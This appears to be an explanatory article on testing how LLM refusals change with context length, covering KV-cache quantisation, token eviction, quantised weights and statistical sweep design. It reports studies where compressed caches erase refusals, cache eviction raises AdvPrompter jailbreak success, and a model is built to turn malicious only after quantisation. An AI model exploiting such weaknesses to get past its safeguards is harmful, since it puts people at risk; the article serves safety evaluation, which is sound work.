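Verma's speed test probably has a similar problem. It lists 179,737 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B with 28k-token prompts on one H100. Even without counting the attention computation, that rate would require nearly three times the card's peak 16-bit speed. The hybrid Qwen3.5-9B processed 34,835 tokens per second, which is physically possible, so the test may have compared cached prompts with uncached ones. It doesn't show which model would finish a sweep sooner.

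Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, on an A100 data-centre card. With 32k-token prompts, the median wait for the first token was between 90 and 750 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 6 to 9 seconds. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 2.6 seconds for such a prompt even at the card's peak speed, so the medians probably include cached prompts. The researchers did not record how often the engine reused its cache. The slow requests are a better guide than the median for planning a sweep, although their times include some waiting for other users' requests.

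An evaluator can avoid this problem by timing a few prompts that begin with different text, since the engine can reuse only a shared beginning. Those runs should include the longest planned length, because a test at 4,096 tokens won't reveal a spill into main memory at 32,768.

Generation also slows as the context fills, since the model reads the whole cache for every new token. In the Ollama tests by Banterhearts, Llama 3.2 3B generated 99 tokens per second after a 512-token prompt and 47 after 32,768 tokens. For Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights, a full 131,072-token cache is nearly four times the size of the weights, so the card reads almost five times as much data per token as it does with a short prompt. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers may spend more time generating them than processing the prompt.

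## Do memory-saving methods change safety behaviour?

An 8 GB card has room for about 13,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B's KV cache at 16 bits per value. An evaluator who wants to test 16,384 tokens might switch to an 8-bit cache for that run only. If the model then refuses less often than it did with short prompts, the cause could be the longer prompts or the less precise cache.

The effect of memory-saving methods on safety behaviour depends on the model and the degree of compression. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models on harmful requests. With a simulated 8-bit cache, no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals on the AdvBench benchmark, though one lost 10% on HarmBench. With a simulated 4-bit cache, one model lost 90% of its AdvBench refusals and four lost less than 1%.

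### How quantisation changes the cache

Quantisation stores each number as one of a limited set of levels. With b bits there are 2^b levels, so 16 at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits. A common method spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and largest number in a group:

scale s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

zero point z = round(−min / s)

stored integer = round(x / s + z)

recovered value = (stored integer − z) × s

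Suppose a key vector has the entries 0.4, −0.6, 1.3 and 14.4. The range is 15, so at 4 bits the scale is 1 and every recovered value is a whole number.

| Original | 4 bits, one scale | 4 bits, large entry kept separate | 8 bits, one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.63 | −0.59 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| 14.4 | 14 | 14.4 | 14.41 |

With the query (2, 1, 1, 0), the original key gives an attention score of 1.5 and the 4-bit key gives 0. Ignoring the division by √d, the token's weight before normalisation shrinks by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. The large entry contributes nothing to this score, but it sets a scale too coarse to preserve the small entries. A position in the vector is called a channel, and one with unusually large values is an outlier channel.

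Engines can reduce this error by using more scales, though each extra scale takes a little memory. One scale might cover all of a layer's channels for one token, a group of 64 channels, or a single channel.

Errors in keys usually do more damage than errors in values. A key error changes a score inside the exponential, so it can shift attention from one token to another. A value error changes only the information taken from a token, in proportion to that token's attention weight. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the mean squared error at 4 bits was also 4 to 87 times as large for keys as for values. In Qwen-2.5-7B, quantising only the keys to 4 bits turned 475 of 515 refusals into compliance, while quantising only the values turned 3. The counts were closer in Mistral-7B, at 38 of 328 refusals for keys and 29 for values.

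### Settings and savings

llama.cpp and Ollama offer 8-bit and 4-bit integer caches, and vLLM offers 8-bit floating-point ones. The table shows the savings for one 32,768-token sequence in Qwen3-8B, whose 16-bit cache takes 4.5 GiB.

| Engine | Setting | Cache size |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | `--cache-type-k` and `--cache-type-v` | 2.4 GiB with `q8_0`, 1.3 GiB with `q4_0` |
| Ollama | `OLLAMA_KV_CACHE_TYPE` | 2.4 GiB with `q8_0`, 1.3 GiB with `q4_0` |
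| vLLM | `--kv-cache-dtype` | 2.25 GiB with `fp8_e4m3` or `fp8_e5m2` |

The `q8_0` and `q4_0` formats store a 16-bit scale for every 32 numbers, so they use 8.5 and 4.5 bits per number. llama.cpp has separate settings for keys and values, so an evaluator can keep the keys at 16 bits and compress only the values. With 4-bit values, the cache in the example takes about 2.9 GiB. These options change between releases and can depend on other settings, such as the attention method, so the evaluator should check the startup log for the cache type the engine used.

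### Eleven models at lower precision

Xu and colleagues tested models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and kept their weights at 16 bits. The 1,894 prompts came from five benchmarks:

- AdvBench: 520 harmful requests
- HarmBench: 320 harmful requests
- XSTest: 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them
- IFEval: 541 tests of instruction following
- the researchers' own set: 63 harmful, privacy and jailbreak prompts

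The models used greedy decoding and wrote at most 256 tokens. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance. The main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that become compliance after compression.

| Share of AdvBench refusals lost | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
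| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

Models start to lose refusals at different precisions. At 6 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 5 of the 18 directly harmful requests it had previously refused in the researchers' own set, and at 5 bits it complied with 15. Gemma-2-9B had no comparable loss until 2 bits. Even the larger Qwen-2.5-72B lost nearly all its refusals at 2 bits.

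These tests simulated a compressed cache by rounding each value and converting it back to 16 bits. Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on a consumer RTX 3090 with 100 AdvBench prompts. The refusal rate fell from 99% to 93% with the `fp8_e4m3` cache and to 69% with `fp8_e5m2`. The simulated 8-bit integer cache had removed only 0.2% of this model's refusals, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how a cache affects refusals. The `e5m2` format covers a wider range of numbers than `e4m3`, but with larger gaps between neighbouring values.

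The 4-bit results may overstate how many refusals a model would lose with llama.cpp's `q4_0` format. The simulation used one scale for all of a layer's channels at each token, which is much coarser than llama.cpp's blocks of 32 values. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits in the simulation, but only 13.8% with KIVI, a method that gives each key channel its own scale. The paper doesn't test `q4_0`, so its results don't establish how large the loss would be with that format.

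### Does perplexity miss the damage?

Developers often judge compression by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Xu and colleagues argue that perplexity can stay almost unchanged while a model's refusal rate falls. Their data support this for moderate drops in the refusal rate, but not for the most severe ones.

| Model and cache | Perplexity relative to 16 bits | Refusals lost | Overall refusal rate |
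|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03 times | 15.2% | 63.1% to 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 4.8 times | 1.7% | 93.1% to 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 9.1 times | 51.6% | 93.8% to 47.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6,900 times | 90.3% | 99.0% to 10.0% |

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of a silent failure. After compression, it complied with 50 of the 328 requests it had previously refused, while perplexity rose only 3%. But it also refused about 44 requests it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate barely moved. A measure that counts changes in only one direction will rise whenever compression disturbs the answers, even if the model refuses just as often overall. The 50 newly answered requests still matter to an operator, but "collapse" better describes what happened to Qwen-2.5-7B.

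Whenever a model lost more than 40% of its AdvBench refusals, its perplexity was at least 4.9 times the 16-bit value. But Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose almost as much at 3 bits with hardly any loss of refusals, so perplexity can't replace a safety test.

Nor can a capability benchmark. Average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change, as it did when Verma turned on prefix caching.

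Some of the answers counted as lost refusals may also be incoherent rather than compliant. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 97% of XSTest's safe requests, up from 5%, but stopped refusing most of AdvBench's harmful ones, which suggests that it could no longer respond sensibly to either. However, WildGuard's labels can't simply be dismissed, because two people who labelled a sample of answers found nearly the same loss of refusals, even though they were told to count garbled text as refusal.

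Garbled text did distort the results for Llama 3.1 8B at 3 bits. Compressing only the keys turned 18 refusals into compliance, but compressing both keys and values turned only 8. Xu and colleagues examined 16 prompts that accounted for the difference. Answers to these prompts averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys compressed, but just 76 characters of mostly incoherent text with both compressed. WildGuard had labelled these short answers as refusals. Precision tests, like fill sweeps, therefore need a separate label for incoherent output.

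### Why some models lose their refusals

The proposed explanation is that refusal depends on a few directions in the model's internal vectors, and that outlier channels determine whether compression preserves those directions. An outlier can erase the small values in other channels, as in the worked example. If refusal depends on those values, separate scales should restore them. Separate scales should help much less if refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, and protecting a few layers may not be enough if many contribute.

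To tell these cases apart, Xu and colleagues quantise the model's most sensitive layer in two ways and compute

per-channel reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with one scale per channel) / (refusals lost with one shared scale)

The result was 100% for Gemma-2-9B, which means that separate scales prevented all the losses from that layer. It was 54.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed part of the cache, which show that both the location of the error and the choice of scale matter. Quantising only the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B's cache to 3 bits eliminated 82.9% of its AdvBench refusals. In an otherwise 4-bit cache, keeping the first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced the loss from 92.0% to 2.7%.

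The evidence that safety is especially fragile is weaker. The paper describes safety features as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model's representations as a whole, but this range comes from an assumption. In the derivation, the ratio is 1/α, where α is the signal energy per dimension in the safety directions divided by the average. The researchers assume that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01 because those values would match the results.

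The paper measured error along the refusal direction in two models and found it 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B. But Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large, so only a factor of about 1.8 is specific to that direction. The paper takes a per-channel reduction below 30% to indicate refusal in outlier channels, but no model scored that low, so there is no clear example of that case.

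In one case, however, a model's ability to follow detailed instructions declined before its refusals did. With an 8-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B failed 23% of the IFEval tasks it had passed at 16 bits but lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals.

### Removing tokens from the cache

Token eviction saves memory by deleting the keys and values of whole tokens. The context shift in llama.cpp deletes them by age, but most research methods are designed to keep the important tokens, typically those that receive the most total attention from the last few tokens of the prompt. One such method, FastKV, processes every token up to a middle layer and passes only a fraction to later layers. The engine still processes the whole prompt at first, so comparing token counts would not reveal the deletion.

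*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with FastKV set to keep 25% of tokens, using AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write jailbreaks. Averaged over ten random seeds, the attacks' success rate rose from 44.0% without FastKV to 50.6% with it when Llama itself wrote them, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when Mistral-NeMo did. FastKV lowered Llama's average score on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, by only 1.6 points.

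Ni and Lao suggest that the jailbreak text draws attention away from the harmful words, so FastKV deletes those words and the later layers have too little reason to refuse. Their own remedy makes this explanation doubtful. AnchorKV changes a token's importance score to

new score = attention score − λ × average attention score × harm score

where the harm score is higher for tokens whose keys resemble those of harmful prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes harmful words more likely to be deleted. If deleting them caused compliance, AnchorKV should have made the attacks more successful. Instead, at λ = 10, success fell from 68% to 13% in a test with one seed. RobustKV, an earlier defence, also works by deleting the tokens that receive the least attention, which often include the harmful request.

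The scoring method could explain part of the conflict. Ni and Lao counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, such as "I apologize". If a model's later layers have no access to the harmful words, it might write something harmless or incoherent, and the attack would still count as a success. At λ = 300, where AnchorKV deleted much of the prompt's useful content, measured success rose to 78%. Eviction clearly changes how often this model refuses, but the study doesn't show how often it leads to usable harmful answers.

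### Quantised weights

As with the cache, an evaluator who uses 16-bit weights for short prompts and 4-bit weights to make room for long ones is testing two different models. *Q-resafe* (2025), which Xu and colleagues cite, found consistent safety losses across 66 quantised variants. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), which they also cite, showed that an attacker can build a model that becomes malicious only after someone quantises it.

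Verma warns that a quantised model's behaviour can depend on the task and on the software that produced it. A report should therefore name the exact model file, not just say "4-bit". It should also give the cache type, because weight and cache compression may interact. A 4-bit model with an 8-bit cache is a natural choice for a GPU with little memory, but Xu and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits in every test, so their thresholds may not apply to it.

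### Does compression do more harm in long prompts?

Xu and colleagues ran one small test that varied both cache precision and filled length. They put between 512 and 8,192 tokens of encyclopaedia text before 100 AdvBench prompts and compared a 4-bit cache with a 16-bit one at each length. With the 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 91% to 100% of its refusals at every length. Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8%, with no steady trend across lengths. The researchers conclude that length does not systematically worsen the loss of refusals.

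The test could easily have missed an effect, though. Qwen-2.5-7B had almost no refusals left to lose, so longer prompts could hardly make its result worse. Mistral-7B refused only about 63 of the 100 prompts at each length with a 16-bit cache, so its range runs from about one lost refusal to about nine. WildGuard was among the worst classifiers on long inputs in *LongGuard*, so if it also read the filler, its labels may have become less reliable as the prompts grew. The longest prompts, at 8,192 tokens, were also short compared with those that lead people to compress the cache. There is no comparable evidence for 8-bit caches or for the longer prompts in most fill sweeps.

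### The precision check

The evaluator should find the cache precision that the longest prompt needs and use it at every length, then repeat a short condition at 16 bits. Write R(length; bits) for the refusal rate. The change in the opening example splits into

R(16,384; 8) − R(4,096; 16) = [R(16,384; 8) − R(4,096; 8)] + [R(4,096; 8) − R(4,096; 16)]

Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests at 4,096 tokens with a 16-bit cache, 74% at the same length with an 8-bit cache, and 66% at 16,384 tokens with an 8-bit cache. Compressing the cache on short prompts accounts for 6 points of the 14-point fall, and lengthening the prompts with an 8-bit cache accounts for the other 8. Without the 8-bit run at 4,096 tokens, the evaluator would attribute all 14 points to length.

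The 8-point effect was measured on the compressed model and might be smaller or larger with a 16-bit cache. A fourth run can test this at the longest length that fits at both precisions, which could be 8,192 tokens on the 8 GB card. If compression lowers the score by 6 points at both 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, there is no sign that its effect depends on length over that range. If it lowers the score by 12 points at 8,192, part of the apparent length effect comes from compression lowering scores more in longer prompts.

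The comparison should count changes in both directions for each prompt, because about 94 of Mistral-7B's answers changed while its refusal rate stayed stable. Repeating the 16-bit run shows how many answers change without any compression. The weight file and the key and value types should also stay the same throughout the sweep.

Eviction is harder to hold constant, because either the number of tokens kept or their share of the prompt changes with length. Keeping 25% of tokens leaves 1,024 of a 4,096-token prompt and 4,096 of a 16,384-token one. Keeping a fixed 1,024 tokens leaves 25% of the shorter prompt but 6% of the longer one. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of length alone should therefore turn eviction off.

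## How should a sweep be designed and analysed?

An evaluator with a 24 GB graphics card can run a full context-length sweep of an 8-billion-parameter model in about a day. The protocol below uses Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights in llama.cpp. At 32,768 tokens, the model's native length, a 16-bit KV cache takes 4.5 GiB, so no run needs a compressed cache or position scaling. The 16-bit weights would also fit on the card and suit a claim about the model as Qwen released it, but text generation would be slower.

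The test set contains 160 harmful requests and 160 matched benign ones. The model answers each in a single reply, with thinking off and greedy decoding.

### The three stages

The first stage is a setting sweep. Every prompt is 2,048 tokens long and contains the request and some unrelated prose. The configured window is 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 or 32,768 tokens. The 4,096 setting is run again after a restart to measure ordinary run-to-run variation. Because all prompts are the same length and fit in every window along with the answer, neither prompt length nor truncation can explain a difference between settings.

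Stage two is a fill sweep. The context window stays at 32,768 tokens, so the window setting can't explain differences between conditions, and the filled length is 2,048, 8,192, 16,384 or 28,672 tokens. The filler is either unrelated prose or descriptions of other tasks, and all of it goes either before or after the request. Every item appears in all 16 conditions.

The benign items test for a general loss of ability, the two fillers test for competition from other instructions, and the two positions test whether the request's distance from the answer has an effect. Stage two can't separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Separating them would require extra runs with several copies of the request.

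Each item should use the same filler passage at every length, with longer prompts including more of it. Otherwise, an odd passage that appears at only one length could create a bump in the curve. Spreading the items over 20 or more passages also keeps any single passage from determining the result.

Stage two used a 16-bit cache throughout, so cache precision can't explain its results. Stage three repeats one short condition, the 2,048-token prompt with unrelated prose before the request, using an 8-bit cache. This tests whether short-prompt results would carry over to an 8-bit cache on a smaller card.

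The 24 GB card also has enough memory to repeat the 28,672-token condition with the 8-bit cache. This would add 320 trials and test whether compression does more harm in long prompts.

| Factor | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configured window | 4,096; 8,192; 16,384; 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 | Window in the startup log |
| Filled length | 2,048 | 2,048; 8,192; 16,384; 28,672 | 2,048 | Tokens sent and tokens processed |
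| Filler | Unrelated prose | Unrelated prose; other tasks | Unrelated prose | Passage used |
| Filler position | Before the request | Before; after | Before the request | First token of the request |
| Cache precision | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | Key and value types in the startup log |
| Output cap | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | Tokens generated, stop reason |
| Model file, template, engine, position scaling, decoding | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Versions, file hash, launch options |
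| Prefix caching | Off | Off | Off | Tokens reused, processing time |
| Parallel requests | One at a time | One at a time | One at a time | Number of sequences |
| Judge | Fixed, sees no filler | Fixed, sees no filler | Fixed, sees no filler | Judge version, label |

### Trials, tokens and running time

Hardware Corner, a website that tests graphics cards, measured the speed of Qwen3-8B at 4 bits in llama.cpp on both common 24 GB consumer cards. When the context grew from 16K to 32K, the RTX 3090's prompt processing fell from 2,572 to 1,715 tokens per second and its generation fell from 87 to 68. The RTX 4090's prompt processing fell from 6,721 to 4,224 tokens per second and its generation fell from 104 to 78.

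If the average answer is 400 tokens long, a trial with a 28,672-token prompt takes about

28,672 / 1,715 + 400 / 68 = 16.7 + 5.9 = 22.6 seconds

on an RTX 3090. The table uses the 16K speeds for all shorter prompts, which slightly overstates their time.

| Part | Trials | Prompt tokens | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (described below) | 80 | 1.2 million | 19 minutes | 11 minutes |
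| Stage one, including the control | 1,600 | 3.3 million | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Stage two | 5,120 | 70.8 million | 16.6 hours | 9.7 hours |
| Stage three | 320 | 0.7 million | 29 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Total | 7,120 | 75.9 million | 19.8 hours | 12.1 hours |

These times exclude restarts and judging. If every answer reached the 1,024-token cap, the total on an RTX 3090 would be about 35 hours.

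Evaluators can time their own GPU with llama.cpp's *llama-bench*, whose `-d` option fills the cache to a chosen depth before the measurement. *llama-bench* leaves out the time for tokenizing the prompt and choosing each token, so the real sweep will be a little slower.

### Before the scored runs

The output cap needs calibrating first. Verma recommends using held-out items and raising the cap until almost no answers reach it and the score stops changing by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. For this sweep, the evaluator could run 20 harmful and 20 benign items from outside the test set at context lengths of 2,048 and 28,672 tokens. Both lengths matter because answers may get longer or shorter as the context fills.

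With greedy decoding, one run per prompt is enough, because raising the token cap does not change the tokens generated before the lower cap. The evaluator can generate up to 2,048 tokens per answer and count how many answers would have finished within 256, 512 or 1,024. A reasonable rule is to use the smallest cap at which at least 79 of the 80 answers finish. The table assumes that this cap is 1,024.

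The evaluator should also write down the exclusion rules before seeing any scored results:

- After a server error, retry twice, then record the error and leave that pair out of the comparison.
- If the number of tokens processed differs from the number sent, fix the cause and repeat the whole condition.
- If an answer reaches the cap before its outcome is clear, keep it, label it truncated, and report the range of possible rates.
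- If the judge returns no label, have a person label the answer without knowing the prompt length.
- If more than 2% of trials in any condition end in server errors, stop the sweep and find out why.

Timeouts need special attention because they can remove harmful answers more often than refusals. At the speeds that Hardware Corner lists for an RTX 3060, a 28,672-token prompt takes about 37 seconds to process. A 50-token refusal would finish in 39 seconds, but a 1,024-token harmful answer would take about 70 seconds. With a 60-second timeout, the evaluator would lose the long harmful answers and keep the refusals, and the model would look safer at that length.

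Choosing items by their result on short prompts causes a similar problem. If the test set contains only requests that the model refused in a pilot with short prompts, the refusal rate can fall at other lengths but cannot rise, and chance alone would cause some of them to be answered.

### Run order and fresh caches

In stage two, the evaluator should shuffle all 5,120 trials. If all the short prompts ran first, a change in the judge model or a machine fault halfway through could look like an effect of length. Stage one needs a restart for every window, so complete shuffling isn't practical. The evaluator can instead split the items in half, run each half at every window, and randomise the order of these blocks.

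Prefix caching would affect the two filler positions differently. When the filler comes first, items that share a passage open with the same text, so the engine could reuse most of the cached keys and values. When the request comes first, the prompts differ almost from the start, so the engine would have to compute nearly all of them afresh. Turning caching off makes the sweep slower but keeps the two positions comparable.

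### Comparing the same items at two lengths

Suppose the model refuses 80 of the 160 harmful requests at 2,048 tokens and 64 at 28,672. Every request ran at both lengths, so the evaluator can count how many were refused only at the shorter length and how many only at the longer one.

| | Refused at 28,672 | Not refused at 28,672 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at 2,048 | 56 | 24 |
| Not refused at 2,048 | 8 | 72 |

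McNemar's test uses only the 32 items that changed. If length had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version of the test. Its p-value is the probability that 32 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 8, which is 0.007.

The evaluator should report the size of the change too. With b items changing one way, c the other way and n items in total, the standard error of the difference is

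√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is 3.4 percentage points. The refusal rate fell by 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17.

The same test works for the harmful completion rate and, on tasks accepted at both lengths, for the completion rate among accepted tasks.

### How many items are enough?

For a paired comparison, the number of items depends on ψ, the share of items that change in either direction, and δ, the difference between the two directions:

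n = (1.96·√ψ + 0.84·√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If 15% of items change one way and 5% the other, ψ is 0.20 and δ is 0.10, and the evaluator needs about 155 pairs. The test set therefore has 160 harmful items.

Distinguishing a 50% refusal rate from a 40% one takes about 388 items at each length if the comparison is unpaired. Items differ a lot in how readily a model refuses them, and testing the same items at both lengths removes that variation from the comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

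Kotawala also warns against calculating the number of pairs by multiplying the sample size for an unpaired test by one minus the correlation between the two sets of answers. With the sample size from G*Power or R's `pwr` package, this gives about half the number needed. For the example above, it would give about 75 pairs, while Kotawala's own formula gives 150, close to the 155 from the formula here.

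After the sweep, the evaluator can work out the smallest change that the test would probably have detected. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives the formula

smallest detectable change = 2.80·√(ψ/n)

In that study, 35 of 200 items differed between two methods, so the smallest detectable change was 8.3 points. With 160 items, the smallest detectable change is 7 points if 10% of items differ, 10 points if 20% do, and 14 points if 40% do. Anything that makes answers less stable therefore makes the sweep less sensitive, even if it affects every length equally.

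Small sweeps can also show patterns that aren't there. Tang and Zheng saw a clean curve in a pilot with three runs per model, and it disappeared when they used eight.

### Variants of one task

The 155 pairs should be 155 different tasks. Using all four versions of *AgentHarm*'s 44 harmful tasks would give 176 items, but the versions of a task share a goal and may all change together. A common adjustment divides the number of items by

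1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the number of versions per task and ρ is the correlation between their changes. If ρ is 0.3, the 176 items carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. The evaluator can estimate ρ from a pilot.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests containing groups of related questions. The correct standard error for a model was 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the one from a method that ignored the grouping.

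McNemar's test assumes independent items, so an evaluator with several versions per task needs a different method, such as a cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all versions of each drawn task at all lengths. Repeating this 10,000 times and recomputing the change in refusals each time gives a confidence interval that accounts for the grouping of versions by task.

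### One model for all the conditions

McNemar's test compares two conditions at a time. A mixed logistic model uses all 16 at once. For the harmful items, it could be

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁x + β₂F + β₃P + β₄xF + β₅xP + u + v

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | log₂(filled length / 2,048), so that adding 1 means doubling the length |
| F | 1 if the filler describes other tasks, 0 if it is unrelated prose |
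| P | 1 if the filler comes after the request, 0 if it comes before |
| u | A random effect for each task |
| v | A random effect for each version of a task |

The coefficient β₁ is the effect of doubling the length when unrelated prose comes before the request. If β₁ were −0.107, an average item's chance of refusal would fall from 50% at 2,048 tokens to 40% at 28,672. β₄ and β₅ show whether the effect of length depends on the filler or its position. To see whether length affects harmful and benign items differently, the evaluator can add the benign items and include terms for harmfulness and for harmfulness times x.

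Both random effects are necessary when tasks have several versions. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with a term for each question's subject but none for the question itself. Adding a term for the question reduced the standard error for comparing two language models from 0.0157 to 0.0130. If every task has only one version, the evaluator should drop u and keep v.

The fitted model can also fail without an obvious error. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the software estimated both random effects as zero even though the questions were related, which left an ordinary model that ignored the grouping. Comparing the result with the cluster bootstrap helps catch this.

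A straight line in log length can't describe a curve that changes direction, as GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate did. If refusal rates at the four lengths were 50%, 35%, 35% and 50%, the fitted line would be nearly flat, and McNemar's test would show no difference between the shortest and longest prompts. The evaluator should therefore fit a second version that gives each length its own coefficient. If this version fits clearly better than the line, the report should show all four rates instead of a single slope.

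Greedy decoding limits what the result can show about normal use. Mandujano Reyes advises against changing the sampling temperature to reduce random variation, because the test then measures the model under settings its users don't have. Greedy decoding is a sensible choice for stage one, where the evaluator wants to know whether the computation changed. To support a claim about refusals in normal use, stage two should run at the users' temperature, with several answers per item. Three answers per item would take about 50 hours on an RTX 3090, and the analysis would have to treat answers to the same item as related.

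### Several comparisons and claims of no effect

Four lengths give six pairs to compare. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4%.

The Holm correction is less strict than the Bonferroni correction but still limits the overall risk of a false positive. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

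The evaluator should decide how many tests to count before the run. For this sweep, the main analysis could compare refusals of harmful requests at each longer length with those at 2,048 tokens, using only prompts with unrelated prose before the request. That is three tests, so the p-value of 0.007 in the earlier example is below the first limit of 0.017. Testing all four combinations of filler and position would raise the count to twelve and lower the first limit to 0.0042, so the same result would fail. Detecting a 10-point fall at that stricter limit would take about 270 pairs.

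To claim that length has no effect, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, because a large p-value is not enough. The evaluator first chooses the largest change that would be too small to matter. If that is 5 points, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between lengths must lie entirely between −5 and +5.

| Items that changed, out of 160 | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
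| 3 one way, 2 the other | 0.6 points | −1.7 to 2.9 | No effect as large as 5 points |
| 16 one way, 16 the other | 0 points | −5.8 to 5.8 | Undecided |

McNemar's test detects no difference in either case, but only the first case supports a claim of no meaningful effect. If 20% of items change and the true difference is zero, the evaluator needs about 685 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. If only 3% change, about 100 pairs are enough. With 160 items, stage one could therefore plausibly establish that the window has no meaningful effect, but stage two probably couldn't do the same for length.

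### Reporting where a change begins

A sweep tests only a few lengths, so it can't give the exact length at which refusals start to fall. Suppose the main analysis gives these results:

| Filled length | Refused, of 160 | Items that stopped being refused since 2,048 | Items that became refused | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 80 | – | – | – |
| 8,192 | 78 | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 16,384 | 66 | 22 | 8 | 0.016 |
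| 28,672 | 64 | 24 | 8 | 0.007 |

The falls at 16,384 and 28,672 tokens remain significant after the Holm correction. At 8,192 tokens, the 90% interval for the fall is −1.7 to 4.2 points, within the 5-point margin. The evaluator can then write, "With unrelated prose before the request, the fall in refusals became detectable between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and any change at 8,192 was smaller than 5 points."

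Without the equivalence result at 8,192 tokens, the evaluator could say only that the fall began at or below 16,384. If the fall had already appeared at 8,192, the threshold would lie between 2,048 and 8,192. If no fall had appeared at any length, the report should say that the sweep detected none up to 28,672 tokens and give the smallest change it could have detected.

The cluster bootstrap can show how stable the interval is. For each of the 10,000 resampled sets, the evaluator records the first length that meets the criterion. If the fall starts between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens in 60% of the sets and elsewhere in the rest, the report should give those shares. A follow-up at 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens could narrow the range, preferably with new items, because the original ones may have produced that range by chance.

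### A ranking that failed its own audit

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026), an audit published in September 2026, shows how much can depend on choices like these. Sarkar ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted a prompt's structure, such as its rules and conditions, when given the same prompt several times. The average overlap between repeated answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. Sarkar then checked whether the ranking held up.

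A cluster bootstrap over the prompts supported only the bottom of the ranking. The last model stayed last in 99% of resampled sets, and the one above it kept its rank in 86%. The top two models each kept their rank in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The first-place model had results for only three prompts, while the second-place model had results for 22.

A comparison between two context lengths should use only items with results at both, because the scores can differ misleadingly if errors or timeouts remove different items at each length. The same problem arose in a comparison of two MiniMax models, which scored 0.96 and 0.70 because their results came from different sets of prompts. Only two prompts had results from both models, and both models scored 1.00 on each.

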